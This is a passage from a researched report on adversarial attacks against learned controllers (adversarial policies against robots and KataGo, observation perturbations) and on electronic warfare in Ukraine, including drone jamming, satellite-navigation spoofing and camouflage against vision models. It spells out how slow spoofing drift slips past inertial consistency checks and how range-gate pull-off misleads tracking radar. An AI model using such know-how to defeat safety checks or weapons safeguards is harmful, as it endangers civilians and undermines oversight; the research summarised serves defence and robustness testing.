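In *Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Anti-jamming Game of Frequency Agile Radar*, Li, Han and colleagues (2022) looked for equilibrium strategies in a larger game of four pulses. Each pulse has three subpulses, and each subpulse can use any of three frequencies. The jammer can put its noise on one frequency, spread it over all three, or copy the frequency of the first subpulse. The game can unfold in 332 million ways.

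Their method is based on regret, the difference between what an action would have scored and what the current mix of actions scored on average. In the two-frequency game, if the radar picks its frequency by coin toss and the jammer is on A, the radar detects the target 35% of the time on average. It would have detected it 10% of the time using only A and 60% using only B, so the regrets are −25 points for A and +25 for B. The program adds up each action's regrets over many rounds and chooses actions with probability proportional to their totals, ignoring negative totals. In the next round, this radar would therefore use only B. If the jammer learns in the same way, both strategies swing back and forth, but their averages over all rounds approach the equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimisation applies this rule at every decision point in a longer game, and the "deep" version that Li and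 colleagues used estimates the regrets with a neural network.

Exploitability is how much an opponent could gain by playing the best possible response. In tests, deep counterfactual regret minimisation reduced it faster than two other methods. One of these, DQN, sometimes failed to converge when both sides used it.

DQN did better against some opponents that could not adapt. When the radar never repeated a frequency within a pulse, a DQN jammer cut the probability of detection to 68%, while the equilibrium method cut it only to 89%. But when the jammer could only copy the first subpulse, a DQN radar detected the target 89% of the time, compared with 96% for the equilibrium method. The simulations used no radar hardware, and Li and colleagues call them preliminary.

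Learning speed matters as much as the final strategy. A standard learner finds out from each pulse only how well its own choice worked. Liu and colleagues' radar also observes the jammer's choice, so it can calculate how all 81 options would have done. It then updates the probability x(a) of each option a:

xₙ₊₁(a) ∝ xₙ(a) · exp(−η·ℓₙ(a))

Here ∝ means "proportional to", ℓₙ(a) is the loss that option a would have had on pulse n, and η sets the learning speed. A second version predicts the jammer's responses by counting how it has responded to each recent sequence of moves, and learns a separate mix for each sequence.

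In one test, the jammer chose at random among three fixed patterns. After 10,000 pulses, or ten seconds, the predicting radar's average cost was less than 0.001 above the lowest possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simpler version's was about 0.1 above it, and DQN's and the standard learner's were about 0.7 above it. DQN was still improving slowly after a million pulses, which would take nearly 17 minutes.

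This jammer never used the third frequency, so the radar's best response was to stay on it. A jammer that was also learning would soon have found the radar there. When Liu and colleagues had the jammer change its choices over time, the simpler version no longer reached a high SINR.

The predicting version is meant for such jammers, but assumes they follow a fixed rule based on recent moves. If the rule depends on the last pulse, there are at least 81 × 81 = 6,561 sequences to learn. If it depends on the last two, there are 43 million, and the radar would need 12 hours to see each one once. *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games*, a 2024 study of similar contests, includes a jammer that responds to the radar's last ten pulses. No radar could learn a separate response to every such sequence, so it would have to guess which features the jammer uses.

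Many other studies test against weaker opponents. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises most earlier work on learned anti-jamming for treating each time slot as a separate decision, as if the transmitter's choice did not affect the jammer's next move. In *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments* (2025), a network chooses radar waveforms against three types of jamming. The jammer switches between them in a fixed order, in a reversing order, or at random, but never in response to the radar. Success against such a jammer does not show that the policy would work against an opponent that studies it.

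### False echoes

Noise hides a target, whereas deceptive jamming adds targets that do not exist. The jammer records the radar's pulse in a digital radio-frequency memory, alters it and sends it back. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, a survey of the field, describe each false echo as a modified copy of the pulse s(t):

A · s(t − τ) · exp[j(2πf_D t + φ)]

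The jammer chooses the copy's strength A, delay τ, frequency shift f_D and phase φ. An extra delay of 10 microseconds makes the false target appear 1.5 kilometres further away. The radar calculates speed from the frequency shift, so for a radar at 10 gigahertz, an extra 10 kilohertz changes the apparent speed by 150 metres a second. The copy can be weaker than the real echo, as long as it is strong enough for the radar to register it.

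A jammer can also pull a radar's track off a real aircraft. A tracking radar checks for the echo in a short time window around its expected arrival. The jammer first returns a stronger copy at the same moment as the echo, which makes the receiver lower its sensitivity. The jammer then delays the copy a little more with each pulse, and the window follows the copy. If the false target moves away from the aircraft at 50 metres a second, they are a kilometre apart after 20 seconds. The jammer then switches off, and the radar has to search for the aircraft again. Some jammers adjust the speed of this manoeuvre according to how often it has worked, which requires no knowledge of the radar's software.

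The jammer can make the false target appear closer than the aircraft only by transmitting before the pulse arrives, which requires predicting the pulse. A radar that varies its timing or frequency at random is therefore well protected against this. Random variation does not stop a jammer from pulling the track outwards, because a delayed copy of the current pulse is enough.

Learned detectors search the signal for traces of copying. Many convert the echoes into a picture of frequency over time and pass it to a network designed for images. Others process the signal as a sequence, using recurrent networks or transformers, the design behind today's language models. One recent detector combines the two approaches, using one network for the shape of the echo and another for the target's movement over time. These detectors usually output a probability for each known type of jamming, so an unfamiliar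 type gets the label of a known one, as with the signal classifiers described earlier.

Learned detectors largely avoid the need for a signal model and a carefully chosen threshold, both of which statistical tests require. But Calatrava and colleagues warn that these detectors need large amounts of training data and tend to overfit to the simulation that produced it.

Radars in different places can together check whether a target is real without any training data. Each measures its own distance to the target. For a real aircraft, these distances fit a single position, but they do not if a single jammer adds the same delay for every radar. Cooperating jammers can defeat this check if they work out where the radars are and send each one a matching false echo. Operators can then add passive receivers, which transmit nothing and are harder for the jammers to account for.

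### When a controller observes the wrong thing

A false echo can also mislead a controller that decides what the radar does next. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides attacks on learned controllers into those that manipulate what the controller observes or the environment it acts in, and those in which the attacker takes part as an ordinary player and wins through its own behaviour.

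Researchers first attacked observations with perturbations borrowed from image recognition. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested them on programs that had learned four Atari video games with three training methods. All the programs were vulnerable, although those trained with DQN seemed less resistant than the rest. A perturbation computed for one program also interfered with others that had learned the same game. Later attacks, which *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys, can make a controller follow a policy the attacker chooses.

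The two-frequency game shows how this could work on a radar. Suppose the jammer always jams A but tricks the radar into recording B as the jammed frequency half the time. The radar would calculate from these records that A gives a detection rate of 50% and B only 35%. It would therefore use A every time and detect the target with 10% of its pulses. The radar could notice the deception by comparing the 50% it predicted with the 10% it got. Liu and colleagues' guarantees assume that the radar's estimates are right on average, and they point out that a biased estimate adds an error that accumulates.

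### Opponents that break no rules

An opponent can also defeat a controller without falsifying anything. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent, and a normal blocker beat it 47% of the time. The researchers then froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it. Because the runner's policy is fixed, its behaviour is part of the environment, and the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning with the same objective as before. The attacker needs to see the runner's actions but not its weights.

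The new blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner lost its balance. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner saw rather than by physically obstructing it. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone does not explain the result.

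Retraining the runner against this blocker protected it, but a newly trained blocker then beat the retrained runner. The new blocker did physically obstruct the runner, which suggests that repeated retraining might force attackers to play more normally. Victims were also easier to beat when they observed more numbers about their opponent's body, although that information helped them in ordinary games.

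These robots were not especially good at their games, so a stronger player might have been safe. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned mainly by playing itself and plays far better than any human. The attackers could use its network to evaluate any position but could not see its weights.

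Their first program won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers blocked this trick, they trained a second program, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The second program won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, already a superhuman level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the last move.

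The attacking program plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, and training it took only 14% as much computing as training KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The attacking program won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other strong Go programs that it had never trained against, but people have since beaten both with the same strategy.

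Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added practice positions based on the ring attack. The researchers themselves put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train. They also built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a network design that processes the board differently. They then trained new attackers against each:

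| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---:|---:|
| Practice positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

Each of these attackers used some version of the ring. Human players find these versions about equally easy to defend against, but the program had apparently not learned the general idea. The defences made attacks harder to mount, and more search helped against some attackers. After nine rounds, the defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers it had trained against, but it was still vulnerable to the next attack, which it had not seen.

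### How far this applies to radar and weapons

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy place to build a robust program, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and the program is far better than its human opponents. A radar has to deal with attacks that nobody listed in advance. At 1,000 pulses a second, it also has only a millisecond per decision, so it cannot rely on the long searches that helped KataGo.

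The attackers in these experiments could play as many games as they liked against a copy of the victim, an advantage that an enemy would lack. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million time steps. If each step were one radar pulse, that would take about five and a half hours at 1,000 pulses per second. A jammer is unlikely to get that much practice against one radar in combat, and it does not directly see whether the radar has detected the target. However, a frequency game is much simpler than controlling a humanoid robot, so it may take less practice. An enemy that captured a radar, or could build a good simulation of one, could also train in advance. The human victories over KataGo suggest that operators could then use the trick without the software that found it.

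*When Actions Disappear* (2026) attacked self-taught AI players of poker and other games by removing some of their options, much as a jammer makes a frequency unusable. In a family of simplified poker games, removing carefully chosen options did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The players did not recover with further training. This suggests that a radar needs good alternatives at critical moments, such as when it is about to lose a track, more than it needs many frequencies.

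Learned control of aircraft is closer to real use, but it has been tested under easy conditions. An AI agent has flown a modified F-16 in live mock air combat. Gregory Search (2025) points out in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agent received the opposing aircraft's state directly, in fewer than 100 numbers, instead of working it out from sensors. The aircraft had also not faced jamming or an uncooperative opponent. The flights showed that a learned controller can fly the aircraft, but they did not test either of the weaknesses described here.

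A controller that assigns weapons to targets could also be vulnerable to an opponent's legal behaviour. If it had trained on raids in which the fastest objects were always the most dangerous, an attacker could send ten cheap, fast drones ahead of its slower missiles. The controller might then use up its interceptors on the drones, even though the radar had measured everything correctly. This case is hypothetical, and the experiments on robots, Go and radar frequencies do not show how often such a plan would work.

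### Training against opponents that adapt

The most direct defence is to train the controller against the strongest opponent that the engineers can produce:

maximise over π: min over μ of V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the controller's average long-run reward when it follows policy π and the opponent follows policy μ. The problem has the same structure as adversarial training for classifiers, except that the opponent chooses a whole policy instead of a perturbation. Finding that policy takes a lot of computing. In the nine rounds with KataGo, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

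Recent work on language models supports training against opponents that keep learning. In *GPT-Red* (2026), models trained against such attackers resisted new inputs written to override their instructions better than models trained against fixed attackers did. This is encouraging for radar and jamming controllers, although choosing frequencies is a very different task from resisting deceptive text.

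When both sides learn, their strategies may cycle, as in the two-frequency game, where the jammer follows the radar from A to B and back. *GARIP* (2026) tries to prevent this by keeping a policy close to a running average of its own past versions. It tests robustness by freezing the finished policy and training a new opponent against it. Methods of this kind worked better than ordinary self-play in Connect Four and Othello. But in a small game where play did not cycle, ordinary self-play was the hardest to exploit, and a new opponent won only 25% of games against it. Engineers considering this defence for a radar should therefore run the same test on their own game.

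Wang and colleagues suggest using the regret-based methods that have beaten professional poker players, and Li and colleagues had already applied one to radar. A true equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum level of performance, which training against fixed opponents cannot do, but the guarantee covers only the moves included in the game. Suppose that the jammer in the two-frequency game could also spread its noise over both frequencies, cutting detection to 30% on A and 20% on B. The radar's original mix, with 38% of pulses on A, would then detect the target only 24% of the time instead of the guaranteed 41%. If its designers had included this move, the radar would have used A for two-thirds of its pulses and been guaranteed a detection rate of 27%.

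### Hiding the strategy

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, propose that a radar make its priorities harder to work out. In their scenario, a target probes the radar by changing its manoeuvres and watches how it divides its limited resources. The target then applies a test that economists use to infer what shoppers value. If the radar chose setting X when it could have chosen Y with resources to spare, and later chose Y when it could have chosen X with resources to spare, no fixed set of priorities can explain both choices. If its choices contain no such contradictions, the target can calculate a range of priorities that would explain them.

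The defence is for the radar to make slightly worse choices on purpose, so that its true priorities only barely fit its behaviour. The radar sets a limit on lost performance and searches within it for the changes that most mislead the observer. In simulations of waveform selection and beam allocation, a small loss of performance largely hid the strategy.

Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the observer does not know about the masking, and that the masking is designed with knowledge of the observer's method. An observer that suspected deception could allow for it. An equilibrium mix of frequencies does not depend on such secrecy, because the jammer gains nothing from learning the probabilities. Masking is more useful for protecting information that the mix does not cover, such as which of several targets has the highest priority for the radar.

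### Falling back on a simpler rule

Engineers can also limit the damage by putting a conventional system around the learned one. In the F-16, a pilot or an AI agent only requests a manoeuvre, and the conventional flight control system moves the control surfaces and keeps the aircraft stable. A radar could similarly return to a fixed random mix of frequencies whenever its learned policy stops working.

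In the original two-frequency game, this rule could cap the losses. Suppose the radar uses its safe mix for 200 pulses, notices that the jammer seems to stay on B, and switches to A. If the jammer was setting a trap, it moves to A at once and detection falls to 10%. A radar that abandons A after 20 such pulses loses about 6 detections compared with staying on the mix, which lowers its detection rate over all 220 pulses by less than 3 percentage points. If the jammer was stuck on B, the radar keeps detecting the target 90% of the time.

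The rule depends on the radar detecting that it is losing, which is easy with noise but hard with a false echo that looks like a successful track. Haigh says military operations have historically been poor at checking whether an action had its intended effect. Testers would therefore have to test the switch under deception, in addition to testing the learned policy and the fallback separately.

Designers face a similar choice about whether a controller should keep learning in service. Gleave and colleagues note that engineers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it so that it does not develop new faults. But a frozen policy gives an attacker a fixed target to practise against. A controller that keeps learning is harder to study in advance, but an opponent can try to make it learn the wrong behaviour, and the version in use is no longer the one the engineers tested.

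## Jamming, spoofing and onboard target recognition in the war in Ukraine

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides must keep changing their drones' software after testing it because the enemy adapts so quickly. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret says in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026) that his jamming unit can lose its ability overnight to bring down a drone when Russian engineers change the drone's programming or hardware. Jamming became so effective against radio links that manufacturers added cameras and software that can complete an attack without a link. A jammer cannot stop such a drone once it has locked on to its target, but an opponent may be able to deceive the camera or the model that interprets its images.

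### Breaking the radio link

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video from its camera, so the drone needs one radio channel for commands and another for video. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes two kinds of Russian jammers. Portable ones protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, while larger ones with powerful generators cover much wider areas.

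A drone that loses its link may keep flying or turn back to the last place where it had a stable signal. Secret's unit exploits drones that turn back by switching its jammer on and off, which keeps them circling until they run out of fuel. The unit has also sent false commands. For a time, it could make a drone disconnect from its operator in order to reconnect. The drone then failed to reconnect and fell to the ground.

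In an article published by Mint, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces estimates that electronic warfare suppresses 70% to 95% of the radio-controlled drones detected in his sector. Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian manufacturer of jamming systems, says its equipment detected more than 11,500 Russian drones in a year and neutralised about 7,500, or 65%. The company confirms its results by intercepting the drones' own video, which is better evidence than a lost radar track, but the company has an interest in reporting a high figure. Both percentages exclude undetected drones. Secret says some pilots have moved their video to frequencies his equipment can't pick up.

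The officer's estimate also excludes drones that don't use radio. If jamming stopped 80% of radio-controlled drones, but a quarter of all drones had no radio link, it would stop only 60% of the total, although the officer would still report 80%.

Drone makers first tried to protect the radio link between drone and operator. KrattWorks, an Estonian company, replaced the original radio in its Ghost Dragon drone with one that constantly searches for bands nobody is jamming, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. Both sides also fly drones controlled through an optical fibre, up to 50 kilometres long, that unspools behind them. These drones have no radio signal to jam, but the cable makes them heavier, slower and less manoeuvrable. The vast majority of drones still relied on radio in November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times.

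### False satellite positions

Many drones and missiles also depend on satellite navigation. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so false signals with small timing errors can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres. The real signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, so signals from a nearby transmitter can easily be stronger.

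Night Watch, a Ukrainian electronic warfare unit, says it uses a system called Lima to disrupt drones, missiles and guided bombs up to 120 miles (190 kilometres) away. It claims that in 2026 Lima diverted two ballistic missiles from a government site in Kyiv into the Dnipro River. It also claims that in November 2025 a false signal made a hypersonic Kinzhal missile turn so sharply that it broke up.

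Around the time of the strike on Kyiv, many phones in the city showed their location as Peru. This is good evidence that someone was transmitting false signals, but not that the signals brought down the missiles. Ukraine will not say how often electronic warfare, rather than a fault in flight, causes a crash, and Mint notes that the two can be hard to tell apart. Several Ukrainian and Western air-defence experts consulted for the article thought that a system like Lima could foil a ballistic missile attack, which makes the claims plausible but does not confirm any particular interception.

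A weapon can check the position it gets from satellite navigation against inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and rotation. Its computer adds up these measurements from a known starting position to estimate where the weapon is. The estimate uses no outside signal, so a jammer cannot interfere with it.

Let d be the difference between the satellite position and the predicted one, and let S be the covariance matrix of d. The test statistic is

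T = dᵀ S⁻¹ d

This is the square of the distance measure that the KTH group used to reject unfamiliar drone signals. If the errors follow a normal distribution and we compare only the two horizontal coordinates, T exceeds a threshold t by chance with probability e^(−t/2). A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives about one false alarm per 1,000 tests.

Suppose that the inertial prediction has a standard deviation of 12 metres in each direction and the satellite position one of 5 metres. If the two errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of √(12² + 5²) = 13 metres. A satellite position 40 metres east and 30 metres north of the prediction gives

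T = (40² + 30²) / 13² = 14.8

and the computer rejects it. Had the position been off by only the 40 metres east, T would have been 9.5 and the computer would have accepted it.

At one test per second, this threshold causes 3.6 false alarms per hour of flight. To reduce that to one per 1,000 hours, engineers would have to raise the threshold to 30.2, which would increase the largest discrepancy that passes the test from 48 to 71 metres.

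The check works well against a sudden jump but poorly against slow drift. Navigation computers normally use satellite positions to correct the inertial prediction, because small sensor errors accumulate. With the uncertainties above, the best correction moves the estimate 85% of the way to each new satellite position. If a false position drifts away from the true one at 1 metre per second, the estimate follows it, the gap between the inertial prediction and the satellite position stays at about 1.2 metres, and T stays below 0.01. After ten minutes, the drone is about 600 metres off course with no warning.

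A second inertial estimate that never uses satellite corrections would avoid this problem but have a large error. A constant error b in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. For b = 0.01 m/s², that is 1,800 metres after ten minutes. If we take this as the standard deviation, the false 600 metres give a T of 0.11. With sensors 100 times more accurate, the inertial error would be 18 metres and T would exceed 1,000. The check is therefore much more useful on an aircraft with expensive sensors than on a cheap drone.

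An attacker can weaken the check by jamming satellite signals before spoofing them. After ten minutes without those signals, the drone with the cheaper sensors would have to accept any position within about 6.7 kilometres of its prediction.

But a position in Peru would fail the check by thousands of kilometres. If Night Watch's account of the Kinzhal is right, either the missile had no effective check or Lima sent it a much more plausible position than the phones received.

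Russia's main reported response has been to use antenna arrays that detect the direction of a jamming signal and reduce their sensitivity in that direction. Night Watch found these Chinese-made arrays on Russian drones and missiles at the end of 2024. Lima's makers took three months to find a countermeasure. The Russians then increased the number of antennas from 4 to 8, then to 16 and 32, each time after an update to Lima. An array of n antennas can generally block at most n − 1 separate directions, so the defender would need more transmitters in different places, or signals that disrupt the array's calculations.

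Even a perfect check would tell a drone only to ignore the satellites. The drone would still need another way to find its position.

### Navigating and attacking by camera

Ukrainian long-range drones find their position by comparing sensor data with stored satellite and terrain data. Ukraine's military intelligence agency has found a similar system, called Susanin, on a recent version of Russia's Geran-4. Positions found this way don't drift over time, so they can also expose false satellite navigation signals that an inertial check would miss.

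Finding such a position is harder over featureless ground and at greater heights. The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that its visual navigation originally worked only below 30 metres because too few features were visible from higher up. Better software and more data raised the limit to 300 metres. A managing director of the German drone maker Quantum Systems says AI still has some way to go before drones can reliably navigate long distances by themselves. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warns that a navigation error by an autonomous drone on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians.

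Onboard vision is most commonly used at the end of the flight. With a $50 to $100 module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot finds a vehicle in the video and flips a switch to lock on to it. One algorithm tracks the vehicle from frame to frame while another steers the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the vehicle's outline as it moves. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone can continue without the pilot. Such a cheap computer can be enough because models trained for specific, predictable tasks such as locking on to a target do not need much processing power, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

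Russia's Molniya, a foam and plywood drone whose first version reportedly cost about $300, has an even simpler system. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, explains that it follows a moving object that stands out from its background but does not determine whether the object is a tank. Because the software only follows the target the pilot chose, the pilot is responsible for identifying it correctly. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025.

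Locking onto a target works against local jammers because the drone's camera can recognise the target from outside the jammers' range. CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat, compared with a jamming radius of 300 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses the jammed 300 metres in about 11 seconds.

But the pilot still needs a usable picture until the drone has locked on. Vladyslav Plaksin, a co-owner of the drone maker PG Robotics, stresses this in 24 Канал's *Останні 500 метрів війни* (2026) and adds that the better the enemy's jamming protects a target, the better the link must be for the pilot to see it. Jamming therefore still works if it reaches beyond the drone's lock-on range.

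A drone that chooses its own target avoids this dependence, and Russia's V2U appears to be one. The V2U carries an Nvidia computer and reportedly uses YOLOv5, a widely available neural network for detecting objects. Bondar reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but that those recovered in October and November had no communication equipment. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. Bondar treats this as evidence of autonomous target selection, but an operator may have played some part in the attack, since V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems. The drones without communication equipment are stronger evidence, because no operator could have reached them.

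*Stop Saying "AI"*, by Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between weapons that use autonomy as a backup when they lose contact and weapons that make the final choice of target within limits set by an operator. It argues that the main concerns with both are reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes. The V2U has much more opportunity to make such mistakes than a drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has just selected.

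### How much onboard guidance improves hit rates

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20% to 70–80%, so hitting a target takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These counts are consistent with the percentages, since a hit takes an average of 1/0.12 = 8.3 drones at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

These rates come from interviews with officials and manufacturers rather than a controlled trial. The same study also describes the improvement as three to four times, which is true only if the original rate was 20%. From 10%, it would be seven or eight times. The improvement also depends on the pilot. Missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10% to 15% of the time, but the best pilots achieve 30% to 50%. For them, a 75% rate would be 1.5 to 2.5 times their current one.

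It also matters which drones the success rate includes. The chance that a launched drone hits its target is

P(hit) = P(lock) × P(hit | lock)

where P(lock) is the chance that it reaches the target area with a working link and locks on. If 90% of locked drones hit, an overall rate of 75% requires 83% of all launched drones to lock on. If jamming or other problems stop half the drones before that point, the overall rate is only 45%. The 70–80% may therefore describe lightly jammed areas, or only the drones that got close enough to lock on.

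Part of the improvement comes from avoiding video delay rather than from resisting jamming. FPV video can take two to three seconds to reach the pilot, and in that time a truck travelling at 64 kilometres an hour moves 36 to 53 metres. Software on the drone receives the camera image almost immediately. One Ukrainian supplier, ZIR System, claims that its module can guide a drone to within about 90 centimetres of a vehicle moving at that speed. In practice, Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

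A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), that a strike 20 kilometres away would have been impossible without AI guidance. The target "appeared to be" a Russian tank. None of these accounts gives the share of attacks that hit a decoy or the wrong kind of object, so we cannot calculate the precision of onboard recognition from them. Hit rates do not measure this precision either, because a drone that hits an inflatable tank may count as a success.

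### Decoys, weather and painted trucks

Both armies use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage. CSIS lists these among the main obstacles to automatic recognition, yet also says that AI can see through decoys and camouflage that fool people. Breaking Defense, however, reports that Ukrainian decoys, such as fake rocket launchers and radars, routinely trick Russian drone operators into wasting ammunition, and that vision algorithms have proved "even easier to deceive". Neither source directly compares people and software on the same decoys. Both may be right, because software may recognize familiar decoys but not new ones. Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models for this reason.

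Fog, rain, snow and darkness also make ordinary and infrared cameras less effective. Smoke should affect an ordinary camera much as fog does, and a defender can produce it when needed. It could also defeat a simple tracker of the Molniya type, because the software must keep the target in view or find it again.

Decoys and paint have less effect on a simple tracker after the pilot has chosen a target. The tracker follows the chosen object whether or not that object looks like a tank, so a decoy has to fool the pilot. Bold stripes might even help the tracker by making a vehicle stand out more from the road.

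Stripes make more sense against a drone that searches for targets by itself. In late spring 2026 Russian trucks began to appear with white zebra stripes or swirling patterns, as Ukraine stepped up attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Many of the attacks used the American-made Hornet, a drone whose software can flag possible targets. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, who said that the Hornet's makers had trained this software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. That footage would have contained few, if any, striped trucks.

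Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told RFE/RL that such patterns would affect a detector if they were missing from its training data. He also explained that engineers may not want a detector to generalise too freely, because a model trained on military buses should not detect school buses. Making the model stricter about what counts as a military bus protects its precision, but may also make it easier to hide one with a new coat of paint.

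The engineers could retrain the model, but Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, expects this to take thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern. Retraining resembles updating a library of radio signals, but the new examples are easier to label because, as Humphreys points out, people can easily see through the disguise. The trucks face a greater danger, according to Newdick (2026) in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and engineers could train a drone to hunt for the stripes. Such a detector would have very high precision, but that precision would fall if someone painted a civilian truck the same way.

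Nobody has published a measurement of how well the stripes work. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) quotes a Russian military channel that doubts the stripes will affect the algorithms in current attack drones. In RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), an expert says the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms and how a drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, says only that it is continuously adapting and that a human always authorises strikes.

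The evidence is somewhat better for an older trick, covering the wings of bombers with tyres, which Russia began doing in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above when it has tyres on its wings. Moore did not give a figure or say whether the tyres had saved any aircraft. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to attract missiles to empty concrete.

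The published accounts of these measures do not suggest that anyone computed the patterns to fool a particular model, as RAND did with the patches it tested in the desert. The trucks' varied patterns look improvised, and the experts say they may work because they are unfamiliar. Computed patterns could still be in secret use, but the accounts show that an army can try to exploit a vision model's weaknesses with white paint and old tyres, without a copy of the model.

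### Effects on friendly forces and civilians

Jamming and spoofing affect every receiver in range that uses the same frequencies. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. Officers say Lima sometimes interferes with them too. Commanders can reduce this interference by coordinating frequencies and times, but a crew under attack may have only seconds to switch a jammer on.

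Electronic interference can also divert a weapon towards civilians, because the defender can rarely choose where it lands. The two missiles that Night Watch says it misdirected fell into a river, but a missile pushed off course over a city could as easily hit homes.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) estimates that satellite-navigation spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024 and affected hundreds of flights, according to Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* (2026). The estimate covers civil aviation in general, so we cannot attribute the whole increase to the war in Ukraine. When an airliner's navigation system shows a false position, its pilots have to fall back on other instruments. Airliners usually have much better inertial sensors than cheap drones, so the consistency check is more useful to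 them, but the crew has to deal with the problem on top of its normal work.

Ships have faced the same problem in other conflicts. The crisis in the Middle East in early 2026 brought the highest concentration of maritime jamming on record, and false or missing positions in the Strait of Hormuz and the Gulf of Aden increased the risk of collisions. Aid workers, peacekeepers and emergency services have also been unable to rely on navigation or communications near the fighting. Countries can report interference to the International Telecommunication Union, but its rules for radio frequencies exclude military use.

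## DARPA's SABER programme and the testing of whole systems

A drone over Ukraine may face jamming, smoke and a decoy on one flight, but most of the experiments described so far attacked one model with one method. Such experiments can be a poor guide to how well a weapon works under attack, because the sensors, data links, tracking software and operators around the model can reduce the effects of its errors or make them much worse.

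A hypothetical driverless vehicle travels at 5 metres a second and checks ten camera frames a second for obstacles. Its classifier reports an obstacle that isn't there in 1.5% of frames, and the vehicle stops only after three such frames in a row. If the errors occur at random, it will stop for no reason about once every eight hours. An opponent could produce the same error rate by putting a painted board beside the route every kilometre, if each board fooled the classifier for three of the 200 seconds that a kilometre takes. The vehicle would then stop at every board. If an operator needed two minutes to check the video and release it, each kilometre would take 320 seconds and the average speed would drop to 3.1 metres a second. A test of the classifier alone would give an accuracy of 98.5% in both cases.

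The operator matters as much as the model here. An operator who released the vehicle within ten seconds would cut the loss of speed from 38% to 5%, but might get into the habit of releasing it in front of real obstacles.

### From GARD to SABER

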